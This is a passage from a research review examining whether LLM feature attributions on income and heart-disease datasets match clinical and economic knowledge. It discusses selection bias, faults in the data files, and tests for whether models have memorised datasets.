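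The scoring method may account for much of this. Half of the 22 nonzero attributions are between 0.40 and 0.55 in size, or about one point on the ten-point scale. If the model adds a point whenever it is given the higher of two cholesterol levels, the attribution will be about 0.45 whether the gap is 11 or 60. The +0.29 could mean the model added a point in only seven of the ten pairs.

PRISM's figure for the effect of sex is −0.53. It has the right sign but is about half the size expected from Diamond and Forrester's figures, which differ by about 1.1 in log-odds between men and women in their fifties with the same symptoms.

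The nearly straight line for ST depression doesn't match clinical practice, which uses a threshold. Doctors would call 0.0, 0.2 and 0.8 normal and 1.5 abnormal. If the model followed this rule, the patients at 0.0 and 0.2 would get about zero and only the patient at 1.5 would get a large value.

The results for heart rate are also uneven. A maximum of 126 gets +0.19, but 118, which is further below the reference value of 137, gets zero. A common rule of thumb puts a person's maximum heart rate at 220 minus their age, so 192 is about normal for the woman of 34. But about half of PRISM's comparisons pair her heart rate with an age of 53, for which it would be exceptionally high. Part of the −0.45 for her heart rate therefore comes from a combination that is very rare in real people.

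### Chest pain

PRISM associates both non-anginal pain and atypical angina with a higher risk than "asymptomatic". This is consistent with Diamond and Forrester, but in the 918-row dataset both types of pain have lower disease rates than "asymptomatic". The last column compares PRISM's two attributions with these rates.

| Type of chest pain | Diamond and Forrester, men aged 50–59 | Patients with disease in the 918-row file | PRISM |
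|---|---|---|---|
| Typical angina | 92% | 20 of 46 (43%) | Untested |
| Atypical angina | 59% | 24 of 173 (14%) | +0.42 |
| Non-anginal pain | 22% | 72 of 203 (35%) | +0.70 |
| Asymptomatic | 10% | 392 of 496 (79%) | Reference |

The way doctors choose patients for angiograms could produce this reversal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men without chest pain have narrowed arteries. Doctors wouldn't normally send such men for an angiogram, but they might refer those with a very abnormal exercise test, say 60 of the 100 men with narrowed arteries and 20 of the other 900. Of the 80 men referred, 75% have narrowed arteries. Now suppose that doctors refer all of another 1,000 men, who have atypical angina, because of their symptoms, and that 400 of them, or 40%, have narrowed arteries. In the hospital's records, narrowed arteries would be more common among the men without pain, even though only 10%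 of the original 1,000 have them.

The selection effect probably varied in size between hospitals. In the original files, 36% of the Hungarian patients had heart disease, compared with 46% in Cleveland, 75% in Long Beach and 93% in Switzerland (calculated from counts in Aha, 1988, *Heart Disease Databases*). Rates in the general population would be unlikely to differ this much between these places.

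The label "asymptomatic" is also misleading. A copy of the Hungarian data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes an "asymptomatic" 45-year-old man who had angina during exercise. The man in Nan and colleagues' Case 1 has the same combination. Angina is a symptom, so the label can't mean that these men had no symptoms. It may mean only that their usual complaint didn't fit the other three categories. A language model that takes the label literally will overestimate the patient's health.

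The signs of the model's attributions match the clinical literature but not the data. They probably also match common belief, since most people would find chest pain more worrying than no symptoms, so we can't tell from the signs whether the model used medical knowledge or the everyday meaning of the words. The order of the two attributions doesn't support the medical explanation, because atypical angina should raise the risk more than non-anginal pain. But the attributions come from two different patients and differ by less than one point on the scale.

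The model's answer was also reasonable given the information in the prompt. PRISM prompted the model to estimate how likely each person was to have heart disease, but didn't mention that doctors had referred them all for an angiogram. Including this in the prompt would better test whether the model can account for how the patients were selected.

Data-driven studies have often accepted the reversed pattern as medical knowledge. In *Explainable AI meets Healthcare* (Dave, Naik and colleagues, 2020), SHAP showed that the asymptomatic category pushed a tree model towards predicting disease. The paper notes that this seems counterintuitive but says that asymptomatic chest pain is the most severe of the four types, even though it defines that type as having none of the three features of angina. *A novel approach for heart disease prediction using strength scores* searched for rules that predict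 the disease and found asymptomatic chest pain in all of them. It reports that a cardiologist validated the findings. The rules may well be right for patients like those in the data, but they would be dangerous advice for someone deciding whether to see a doctor about chest pain.

A researcher who used either paper as the clinical standard would mark PRISM's two positive signs for chest pain as wrong. The papers may also be in language models' training data, though the positive signs suggest that they had little influence here.

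### Faults in the data files

It can be hard to tell which heart-disease dataset a study used. Nan and colleagues describe one with 918 patients and 11 features, but they cite a paper about a different one, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Failure Clinical Records*, which covers 299 patients, all with heart failure. This citation error is harmless, but some faults in the datasets themselves can reverse the result of a comparison.

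A popular Kaggle copy of the Cleveland data has its labels reversed. Aha lists 164 patients without heart disease and 139 with it, but the copy has 138 patients labeled 0 and 165 labeled 1, which users naturally read as "no disease" and "disease". Read this way, about three-quarters of the women seem to have heart disease, but fewer than half of the men do.

*Effectively Predicting the Presence of Coronary Heart Disease Using Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hassan, Iqbal and colleagues, 2022) reports 165 patients with heart disease and 138 without. It concludes that women are more likely than men to have heart problems, that the risk doesn't depend on age, and that people with exercise-induced angina are "considerably less likely" to have heart problems. It also finds surprisingly many heart patients among those with four major vessels counted. The original documentation allows only counts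 from 0 to 3, and the fours almost certainly stand for missing values.

*A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks* (Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed, August 2026) contains the same reversal. Its data again has 165 positive cases and 138 negative ones. Heart disease has a correlation of −0.44 with exercise-induced angina and +0.42 with maximum heart rate, and both signs are reversed. The team had checked the file for missing values and repeated rows, and had even noticed that it was a cleaned copy of the original.

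A model trained on reversed labels learns the reversed patterns just as easily, so its accuracy can still be high. Mohiuddin and colleagues' best model had an AUC of 0.909, and their importance scores also look normal because they have no sign. A zero-shot language model doesn't learn from the labels, so reversing them changes its AUC. A model that scores 0.84 with the correct labels would score 0.16 with the reversed ones. Anyone who gets an AUC far below 0.5 should check the labels before concluding that the model lacks medical knowledge.

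*An active learning machine technique based prediction of cardiovascular heart disease* draws the same conclusions about women and age from 503 cases. These conclusions are wrong, but the cause is less certain because the paper's class counts don't match those in the reversed copy.

The labels in the 918-row file are the right way round. *Increasing transparency in machine learning through bootstrap simulation and shapely additive explanations* reports heart disease in 458 of the file's 725 men (63%) and 50 of its 193 women (26%). It also reports the disease in 85% of patients with exercise-induced angina and 35% of those without it.

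The file with 1,025 rows contains only 302 distinct rows, so most patients appear several times. *Prediction of heart disease and classifiers' sensitivity analysis* (Almustafa, 2020) describes it as data on 1,025 patients. In Almustafa's tests, a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each patient the label of the most similar patient in the training data, was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 83% for naive Bayes, a simpler statistical method. With ten-fold cross-validation, a patient who appears three times has about a 99% chance of having an identical copy in the training data, so the nearest neighbour was usually the same person.

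Repeated rows make a zero-shot AUC look more precise than it is, though they don't inflate the AUC itself. With 302 patients instead of 1,025 rows, the standard error should be about 1.8 times as large. In few-shot tests, a copy of the test patient's row could also appear among the examples with the answer included.

The 1,190-row file on IEEE DataPort has a similar problem. One of its five sources is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Heart)*, whose 270 rows are a slightly different version of a heart dataset already in the repository. The other four sources have 920 rows in total, and removing duplicates from the full file leaves 918, so Statlog seems to have added no new patients.

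In the 918-row file, 172 patients have a cholesterol level of 0, which is impossible in a living person and stands for a missing measurement. Of these patients, 152 had heart disease. The 172 include all 123 Swiss patients, nearly all of whom had heart disease. The zeros therefore make low cholesterol look dangerous. When they are included, average cholesterol is 176 for patients with heart disease and 227 for the others. Excluding them raises the averages to about 251 and 239, so patients with heart disease have the higher average, as expected.

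Darrab, Broneske and Saake (2024), in *Exploring the predictive factors of heart disease using rare association rule mining*, report that the 1,190-row file has no missing values. They sort cholesterol into low, normal and high, but their low category starts at −1, so it includes every patient with no recorded cholesterol. Any rule they find about low cholesterol therefore partly reflects which hospital treated the patient.

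Nan and colleagues don't mention removing the zeros. If they kept them, about 52 of their 300 test patients had a cholesterol level of 0. A language model might treat this as a very healthy result, which would be wrong for most of these patients. The zeros may also have affected the reference row. Its cholesterol level of 212 is supposed to be close to the average, which is 199 with the zeros and 245 without them. If the reference were 245, the patients at 219 and 223 would be below it, and their attributions would be expected to be negative.

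According to OpenML, another dataset-sharing site, 190 of the 294 Hungarian patients have no recorded ST slope. The merged file has a slope for all but one patient, so someone must have filled in the gaps. Darrab and colleagues used five methods to select important features, and all five chose the ST slope. Some of that importance could come from how the missing values were filled in.

### The older model's poor score

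T0 had a zero-shot AUC of 0.54 on the same 918-row file. Hegselmann and colleagues suspected that the selection of the patients and the lack of medical data in T0's training tasks both contributed to the low score.

Chest pain shows how much harm selection could do. Ranking the 918 patients by type of chest pain alone, in Diamond and Forrester's order, would give an AUC of 0.23, far worse than guessing. A model that relied heavily on the textbook pattern would therefore do badly on this file. PRISM's attributions for chest pain are small by textbook standards, and this probably helped its AUC.

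A few labelled examples improved T0's heart-disease predictions. After fine-tuning on 4 patients, its AUC was 0.76, and after 16 it was 0.87. On income, its AUC was 0.84 both with no examples and with 64. We would expect this if the heart data contained strong patterns that the model could not have learned before fine-tuning.

Examples in the prompt also help newer models more on heart disease than on income, but the difference is smaller. When Nan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer on the verbal scale, ten examples in the prompt raised its AUC on heart disease from 0.732 to 0.834, but only from 0.818 to 0.842 on income. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was 0.081 on heart disease and 0.030 on income.

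Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the newer models scored around 0.80 on the same heart data with no examples. T0 had some medical knowledge, though, since it scored 0.68 on a diabetes dataset. Both explanations are probably partly right. Hegselmann and colleagues didn't publish T0's feature weights for heart disease, so we can't check whether chest pain skewed its predictions.

### Predicting death and stroke

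They did publish weights for another medical task, predicting death among a US health insurer's members over 70. T0's zero-shot AUC on this task was 0.70. As with income, they fitted a surrogate regression to T0's predictions. They then compared the five highest and five lowest weights with each feature's relative risk, the death rate of people with the feature divided by the rate of people without it.

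| Feature | T0's weight | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | +0.63 | 2.72 (2.51–2.95) |
| Narrowed coronary arteries | +0.53 | 2.10 (1.94–2.27) |
| Hardening of the aorta | +0.47 | 1.99 (1.81–2.19) |
| Wet macular degeneration (an eye disease) | +0.45 | 2.38 (2.06–2.75) |
| Male | +0.44 | 1.23 (1.14–1.33) |
| Borderline glaucoma, first code | −0.34 | 1.20 (1.03–1.40) |
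| Osteoarthritis, first code | −0.37 | 1.08 (0.82–1.43) |
| Osteoarthritis, second code | −0.39 | 1.23 (1.07–1.40) |
| Female | −0.44 | 0.81 (0.75–0.88) |
| Borderline glaucoma, second code | −0.50 | 0.97 (0.85–1.10) |

All five features with positive weights are associated with a higher risk of death. Of the five features with negative weights, only being a woman is associated with a clearly lower risk. Two are associated with a slightly higher risk, and the relative risks for the other two are too uncertain to tell whether the risk is higher or lower.

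The negative weights may be more reasonable than the relative risks suggest. The relative risks are raw associations, while the regression weights adjust for the patient's other conditions. Osteoarthritis becomes more common with age, so people who have it may die more often because they are older. Among people of the same age, it could be fairly harmless. Age also complicates the comparison for the positive weights. Wet macular degeneration mostly affects the very old, which could explain much of its relative risk of 2.38.

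T0 seems to exaggerate the effect of sex more than that of illness. Its weights for men and women differ by 0.88, while the relative risk of 1.23 between them is about 0.21 on a log scale. For atrial fibrillation, the weight is 0.63 and the log of the relative risk is 1.00. Adjusting for age would probably widen the real gap between the sexes, because women over 70 are on average older than men over 70, but is unlikely to quadruple it.

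PRISM's stroke cases show the same mix of correct signs and odd sizes as its heart cases. High blood pressure and heart disease raise the predicted risk wherever they appear, and current smoking (+0.85) raises it more than past smoking (+0.60). But the actual risk of stroke roughly doubles with each decade after 55, while the model gives nearly the same value to age 68 (+1.15) as to age 82 (+1.17). Blood glucose has the same problem as cholesterol, since a level of 224, which suggests diabetes, gets a lower value (+0.62) than a level of 117 (+0.98).

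The scale may again be partly responsible. The patient with a glucose level of 117 is a healthy woman of 29, so her risk scores were probably near the bottom of the scale. If PRISM divides the scores by ten, moving from 1 to 2 adds 0.81 to the log-odds, about twice as much as moving from 4 to 5. A one-point change would then look bigger for her than for a patient with scores near the middle of the scale.

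### Results for each clinical pattern

The last column of the table shows whether the 918-row file agrees with the clinical pattern.

| Clinical pattern | PRISM's four heart patients | 918-row file |
|---|---|---|
| More disease with age | Recovered, but too weak | Agrees |
| More disease in men | Recovered, at about half the expected size | Agrees |
| More disease with high blood pressure | Recovered, with plausible sizes | Agrees |
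| More disease with high cholesterol | Sign recovered; sizes don't fit | Agrees only without the zeros |
| More disease with high fasting blood sugar | Untested | Agrees |
| Chest pain is worse than no symptoms | Recovered | Reversed |
| Atypical angina is worse than non-anginal pain | Missed, on one patient each | Reversed |
| Typical angina is the worst type | Untested | Disagrees; "asymptomatic" is the worst |
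| An abnormal resting electrocardiogram is a bad sign | Recovered | Agrees |
| Exercise-induced angina is a bad sign | Recovered; the largest effect | Agrees |
| A high maximum heart rate is a good sign | Recovered, but uneven | Agrees |
| More ST depression is a bad sign | Recovered, without the 1 mm threshold | Agrees |
| An upsloping ST segment is better than a flat one | Recovered | Agrees, though some slopes were filled in |
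| A downsloping ST segment is worse than a flat one | Untested | Disagrees; 78% have the disease, against 83% with a flat one |

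## Checking whether the model is recalling the dataset

The income and heart-disease files have been online for decades, so a language model could get a pattern right in three ways. It may have memorised rows of a file, including the answers. It may have read about the file, since tutorials print its opening rows and many papers rank its features by importance. Or it may have learned about pay or heart disease from writing that never mentions the file. Only the third counts as domain knowledge, so researchers need a way to rule out the first two.

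Altering or replacing the data can help, because the explanations predict different results:

| Change | Memorised rows | Remembered text about the file | Knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a digit in each value | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| Reword the columns and drop the file's name | Accuracy falls | Accuracy may fall | Little change |
| Use new people from a new file | No help | Helps if the new data follow the same patterns | Helps as much as before |
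| Look at features on which the file and the literature disagree | Model follows the file | Model follows the file | Model follows the literature |

We have already seen two cases where the dataset disagrees with the literature, one on "asymptomatic" heart patients and the other on the incomes of husbands and wives. Both times the language model's results matched the literature, though the model could still have copied other patterns from the dataset.

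Memorised rows can distort accuracy scores more than attributions. PRISM mixes a person's values with those of the reference row, and most of the resulting rows aren't in the dataset, so the model has no stored answer to recall for them. It is harder to rule out recall of text about the dataset. A model trained on text that describes capital gains as the best predictor in the income data could apply this to any row, real or artificial.

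### Four tests for memorised rows

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard tests. Most datasets circulate as a text file with the rows in a fixed order. A model that can continue the file exactly was almost certainly trained on it, because a person's age and survey weight can't be worked out from the rows before theirs.

- The header test gives the model the opening rows, cut off partway through, and asks it to continue. The model passes if its best attempt gets at least the next row right.
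- The row completion test does the same from random places in the file.
- The feature completion test shows a random row with one nearly unique value missing, such as the survey weight in the income data, and asks for that value.
- The first token test asks only for the first token of the next row. If the rows are in random order, a model that hasn't memorised them can't reliably beat the most common answer.

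The prompts include examples from other datasets, which show the model what to do without revealing anything about the file.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both passed the header test on the income data. In one example, GPT-4 produced the next seven rows without a mistake. But neither model completed any of 250 random rows or 250 survey weights. GPT-3.5 got 24% of the first tokens right and GPT-4 got 27%, while always giving the most common answer would have got 26%. The same tests found memorised rows in other files. For example, GPT-4 completed 222 of 250 rows from a list of Titanic passengers.

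Tutorials often print the opening rows of a dataset, so passing only the header test is better evidence that a model has read about the file than that it has memorised all of it. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) report that models given only the name of the income dataset and its columns could make up new people whose features were correlated much as in the real data. A model can therefore learn a file's patterns without being able to recite its rows. Learning these patterns could affect attributions, and the three tests that use random rows would not detect it.

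A model that fails these tests may still have memorised some of the data. Bordt and colleagues point out that their prompts may fail to bring out text that a model has memorised. Even if a model completes none of 250 random rows, it may still be able to complete up to 1.2% of all rows (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or nearly 600 rows of the income data. Reciting a row is also harder than using it to make a prediction. To recite a row, the model has to produce the exact survey weight, but to predict the income it only has to link a familiar-looking row to its answer.

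When a model passes a recall test, that result needs checking too. On the FICO credit dataset, for example, a model completed a row that contained only −9s and appeared many times in the file. The 1,025-row heart file also has many repeated rows, so a pass on it would need the same caution.

### What happened when the data changed

Financial data provide a clear example of recall. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the value of the NASDAQ share index on 20 consecutive days and asked it to predict the next day's. The average error was 0.07% for 2020, which was covered by the training data, and 1.30% for 2022, which was not. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20%.

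For tables, they compared five well-known datasets with five newer or less accessible ones. Each prompt contained 20 labelled examples, and the data came in four formats:

1. The original format kept the names and values from the file and told the model which dataset it was.
2. The perturbed format changed at least one digit in every nonzero number, by about 1% of its value, and replaced names and other identifiers. It still named the dataset.
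3. The reworded format started from the perturbed data, rounded the numbers, and replaced column names and categories with others that meant the same, such as "Body mass index" for "BMI". It no longer named the dataset.
4. The statistical format called the columns X1, X2 and so on, turned categories into numbers, and rescaled each number so that its original units disappeared.

The changes barely affected the accuracy of a logistic regression, so they did not make the prediction problem harder. The table shows the language models' accuracy, the share of people they classified correctly. The averages are calculated from the published results. The average for new datasets leaves out Spaceship Titanic because it describes a fictional event that no model could know about from the real world.

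| Data and model | Original | Perturbed | Reworded | Statistical | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five well-known datasets, GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Five well-known datasets, GPT-3.5 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four new datasets, GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Adult, GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Adult, GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
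| ACS Income, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| ACS Income, GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Bordt and colleagues report an average drop of six percentage points on the memorised datasets and no such drop on the new ones. The six-point figure matches GPT-4's drop from the original to the reworded format; GPT-3.5 dropped about three points. GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five well-known datasets in their original format, but on only one after rewording, and by no more than the margin of error. If they had tested only the original format, they might have concluded that GPT-4 often outperforms conventional methods.

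Half of GPT-4's total drop in accuracy came from the Titanic data, where its accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.80. On Adult, the income dataset, it fell by only two points, and none of that came from changing the digits. The Adult result fits the row tests, since changing the digits should lower the accuracy of a model that recognises individual people.

Rewording also lowered accuracy on Adult for GPT-3.5 and two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. The four models lost between two and five points. They may have relied on memorized text that the dataset's name or exact wording helped them recall. The drop could also have occurred without memorization, because a model could infer from the name "Adult" that the incomes date from 1994, when $50,000 was a lot of money, and the reworded prompt removed that clue.

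ACS Income is the most useful comparison here. Bordt and colleagues built it from the 2022 American Community Survey, following the design Ding and colleagues created to replace Adult. It has similar features to Adult but covers new people. With the original formats, GPT-4 was five points behind logistic regression on Adult but only two points behind on ACS Income. If GPT-4 had been recalling answers on Adult, we would expect the gap to be smaller on Adult.

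The accuracy on Adult is also less impressive than it looks, because answering "no" for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. The new datasets weren't entirely new to GPT-4, since the version in this experiment had training data up to December 2023, but there was no sign that it had memorised them.

In the statistical format, where a model can't tell what any column means, accuracy fell sharply on nearly all the datasets. The models could still learn something from the 20 examples, but on artificial problems they fell further behind conventional methods as the number of features grew. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the models did well on the new datasets because of their world knowledge. This supports the idea that language models apply real expectations about income when they make predictions from a table, but the experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether each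 expectation was right.

### Newer tests

These results are for old models, and the 2022 survey can no longer be treated as unseen data for current ones. More recent work has found recall in a much stronger model and developed tests that don't require a model to reproduce rows.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) removed all the rows of one class from the labelled examples and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to classify those rows. A method that learns only from the examples will never give the missing label, so eight conventional classifiers scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, one on breast cancer and one on iris flowers, and largely recovered them for two more.

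This test checks whether the model remembers answers, which matters more for prediction than whether it can recite rows. But it can't distinguish memorised rows from remembered text about the dataset. Many tutorials explain that the irises with the shortest petals belong to the species setosa, so a model could supply that label without having memorised any rows.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used two kinds of multiple-choice question. In one, the model sees a real row with a fifth of its columns hidden and picks the missing values from five options. In the other, it picks the real row from five similar ones. They called a dataset contaminated if the model did significantly better than random guessing on either kind. By this standard, the income data was contaminated for all six open models in their final list. Five of those models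 had completed none of 250 random rows in Bordt and colleagues' test.

The models could do this without remembering the file. A model that has learned that teachers usually have degrees can fill in a teacher's education correctly more than one time in five. To account for such guesses, Silvestri and colleagues chose unusual rows and compared the models with baselines that use the frequency of each value. They also repeated the questions with anonymous column names and codes in place of the categories. A lower score on that version doesn't show that the models had remembered the file, because hiding the meaning of the columns also keeps them from using general knowledge.

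Their results also show why a score of zero needs a control. Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 iris rows but got none of 250 first tokens right, although completing a row requires getting its first token right. The first-token zeros therefore probably came from a fault in the set-up, so we can learn little from the zero for the income data on the same test.

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the dataset. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, did this for Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables. The model had scored 99.6% on a dataset about women's employment, and they found all 753 of the dataset's rows in the training data, with the answers and slightly different column names.

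In another dataset, the task was to predict which day of the week an exercise session took place from details that included its date. Gorla and Puduppully found none of the dataset's rows in the training data, but they found 844 entries in unrelated tables that paired one of the test dates with the right weekday. They count this as leakage, which makes sense if the aim is to test reasoning about tables. In a study of learned priors, the equivalent would be a model that had read in many places that managers earn more than sales staff. Such a study is meant to measure that knowledge, so it isn't contamination.

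Testing the model on coarser numbers gives a similarly ambiguous result. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, reports on small GPT-4.1 models that students tested on 18 datasets, including income and heart disease. In a follow-up experiment, replacing exact values with deciles (ten groups of about equal size, ordered from low values to high) removed most of the language model's advantage, while a conventional model trained on the deciles stayed accurate. This would happen if the language model recognised exact rows, but also if it needed real units, since a doctor can do more with a blood pressure of 170 than with "ninth decile". Ding doesn't claim that the models had memorised the data.

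### The heart-disease files

Bordt and colleagues didn't test heart-disease data, but at least two other papers have run some of the same tests on it. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) used a file with the same columns as the 918-row file in Nan and colleagues' study. GPT-4o named every column and scored 56% on the header test. GPT-3.5 named 25% of the columns and scored 22%, and two Qwen2.5 models named none and scored 11% and 13%. The paper classifies the file as seen but didn't test random rows.

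*AutoElicit* (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo could reproduce the original heart data from the UCI repository. The score was the share of characters that would have to change to turn the model's text into the real text. It was 0.00 for the opening rows, a perfect match, but averaged 0.33 for 25 random rows, so the model hadn't memorised the whole file. It's unclear whether 0.33 indicates partial memory, because two heart patients' rows will share many characters by chance. Comparing the real rows with other patients' rows would have provided a baseline.

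GPT-3.5-turbo didn't seem to benefit much from having seen the opening rows. When the researchers asked it for the expected weight of each heart feature, it often gave an average of zero, which indicates no particular direction. GPT-4-turbo's answers were more useful. In another experiment, GPT-4-turbo made up patients as training data. The results on heart disease were so good that the researchers suspected it had reproduced real patients. On a private clinical dataset, the same method did worse than using no prior knowledge.

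Garnelo and Czarnecki included heart disease among their 19 datasets, but it isn't one of the four they name as recalled. No published test seems to cover random rows of the 918-row file, or the two models Nan and colleagues used on it. The evidence so far suggests that older models had seen the opening rows of both heart files, and newer models probably have too. It is unknown how much of the rest they can recall.

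### A procedure for new studies

A study that compares attributions with known patterns could check for recall as follows:

1. Run the four memorisation tests on the exact file and model version in the study. Also run them on the iris data, which most models have memorised, and on a private or artificial file that no model can have seen.
2. Change the digits slightly, remove the dataset's name but keep the year, and see whether the AUC falls for the same people.
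3. List the features on which the file and the literature disagree, and check which one the model's attributions follow.
4. Find a dataset with similar features that appeared after the model's training cutoff.
5. Compute attributions for randomly chosen people from both datasets, using the same method, prompt and reference values.
6. Train the same conventional model on each dataset to find out how much the real patterns differ.

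For income, the American Community Survey provides data on new people every year. The cutoff for a high income should move with wages, and the prompt should state the year. The survey-based dataset has no columns for capital gains or losses, so it can't be used to check the feature with the largest attribution in PRISM's first case. Heart disease is harder, because a fair replacement would need recent angiogram results that no hospital has published. *AutoElicit* shows that testing on data the model hasn't memorised is possible. It used a private dataset on urinary infections in 78 people with dementia, and the models' stated expectations improved predictions there too. That improvement can't have come from memorised rows.

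One new dataset is weak evidence about accuracy, because it may be easier or harder than the old one. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) included a 2026 dataset that none of its language models could have seen, and reports that this dataset had no systematic advantage over seven others. Contamination would favor the older datasets, so a study should also report whether they had an advantage over the new one.

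Attributions are easier to compare because computing them doesn't require anyone's true income or diagnosis, so researchers can use invented people. If changing "some college" to a bachelor's degree adds 0.60 to the log-odds for people in the income file and 0.55 for new people, each with a standard error of 0.05, the difference of 0.05 is smaller than its standard error of 0.07. Memorised rows are then an unlikely explanation for the degree's effect. If the attribution is instead 0.20 for new people, while the conventional model's attribution barely changes, the 0.60 result probably depended on the file.

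Similar attributions wouldn't rule out that the model is recalling text, since it could apply what it has read about the old file to new people. The best check is to look at features on which the file and the literature disagree. In the heart data, if a model rated "asymptomatic" patients as the most likely to be ill, without any mention of how doctors had selected them, it would probably be repeating something it had learned from the file.

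## Changing names, values and examples to find what the prediction depends on

Testing a model on new people can rule out recall of people it has already seen, but it doesn't show whether the predictions depend on the words in the prompt. Researchers can test whether a pattern comes from a feature's meaning by changing that meaning and keeping everything else fixed. Suppose a model predicts a higher income for 16 than for 12 in a column called "Years of education". If the model associates schooling with pay, the effect should shrink when researchers rename the column "Feature 4", and reverse when they ask for the probability of a low income instead.

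Two simpler rules could produce the same positive effect. The model might give a higher answer whenever a number is bigger, or whenever a value contains a word such as "high". The table shows what should happen to a feature's effect under each explanation.

| Change | Knowledge of the subject | A word such as "high" raises the answer | A bigger number raises the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral feature names | Shrinks, unless the values explain themselves | No change | No change |
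| Names swapped between columns | Follows the name | Stays with the word | Stays with the number |
| Values permuted within a column | Follows the value shown | Follows the word shown | Follows the number shown |
| Units changed, and the new unit stated | No change | No change | Changes |
| Outcome reversed | Sign reverses | Sign stays the same | Sign stays the same |
| Labelled examples that contradict the pattern | Weakens, but lasts longer than under neutral names | Weakens as fast as under neutral names | Weakens as fast as under neutral names |

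The model could also be following a subtler rule that matches unpleasant features with unpleasant outcomes. In every row, this rule leads to the same prediction as knowledge of the real patterns, so none of these changes can rule it out. Only testing features that sound better or worse than they are, such as a high heart rate during exercise, can rule it out.

### Neutral and swapped names

Besides shuffling the column names, Hegselmann and colleagues tried listing the values with no names at all. In a separate test, they kept the names but exchanged the values within each column, for example by writing "divorced" for everyone who was married. These are T0's AUCs with different numbers of labelled rows for fine-tuning:

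| Data and prompt | 0 rows | 4 | 16 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, correct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Income, values only | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Income, permuted names | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Income, permuted values | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Heart disease, correct | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Heart disease, values only | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
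| Heart disease, permuted names | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Heart disease, permuted values | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Removing the column names did little harm to the income predictions, probably because values such as "bachelor's degree" are clear without them. In a dataset about cars, where many values are words like "low" and "medium", removing the names cut the zero-shot AUC from 0.79 to 0.48. On heart disease, T0 did slightly better with the wrong names than with the right ones, but its AUC was close to chance either way, so it had little accuracy to lose.

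The drop on income from 0.79 to 0.65 combines two possible effects: the model loses the help of the right names, and the wrong names mislead it. *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by rerunning T0 with neutral names in the same format. Across Hegselmann and colleagues' nine datasets, the average AUC with the right names was 0.112 higher than with permuted names and 0.088 higher than with neutral ones, so most of the 0.112 gap came from the right names helping.

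Results varied widely between datasets. On data about German loan applicants, the right names beat permuted names by 0.066 but did no better than neutral ones, so the whole gap came from the permuted names making predictions worse. On data about a bank's marketing calls, the right names beat neutral ones by 0.089, but permuted names happened to do even better. Sheem and colleagues also checked 25 such comparisons in nine studies. For 18 of them, the researchers explicitly claimed that the added meaning improved prediction, but only one of the 18 had a control that clearly isolated the improvement.

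A study of attributions should therefore use right, neutral and swapped names. Suppose that raising education from 12 to 16 years adds 0.60 to the log-odds when the feature has its right name, adds 0.05 when it is called "Feature 4", and subtracts 0.20 when it is called "Weeks unemployed". The right name increases the effect by 0.55 compared with the neutral name. Comparing it only with the wrong name would give 0.80.

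Another limitation of neutral names is that they hide the cues for both recall and general knowledge, a problem that also affected the multiple-choice tests for recall. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) acknowledges this and extends its comparison of real and masked names to newer datasets, including two sets of artificial records from 2025.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, also used new data. They tested five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific datasets, six of which came out after all the models' training cutoffs. The models had to predict a number, and the score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. With five labelled examples in the prompt, names changed the median R² by these amounts, compared with no names:

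| Names in the prompt | Change in R² |
|---|---|
| Correct | +0.343 |
| Correct, but with the numbers rescaled | +0.234 |
| Shuffled between features | +0.046 |
| Taken from an unrelated subject | −0.063 |

Meaningful names helped little unless they matched the values. Correct names raised R² in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. Of the 100 combinations, 30 used new datasets, so correct names must have helped in at least 23 of those 30, which recall of the datasets can't explain.

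Their most direct test used 25 formulas in which two inputs play different roles. For example, the amount a beam bends is inversely proportional to its width multiplied by the cube of its depth. All five examples in the prompt had equal width and depth, so they couldn't show which input mattered more. The models then had to predict the bending of a beam with, say, a width of 10 and a depth of 20. Width times depth cubed is 80,000 for this beam but 20,000 with the names swapped, so the swap makes the predicted bending four times as large.

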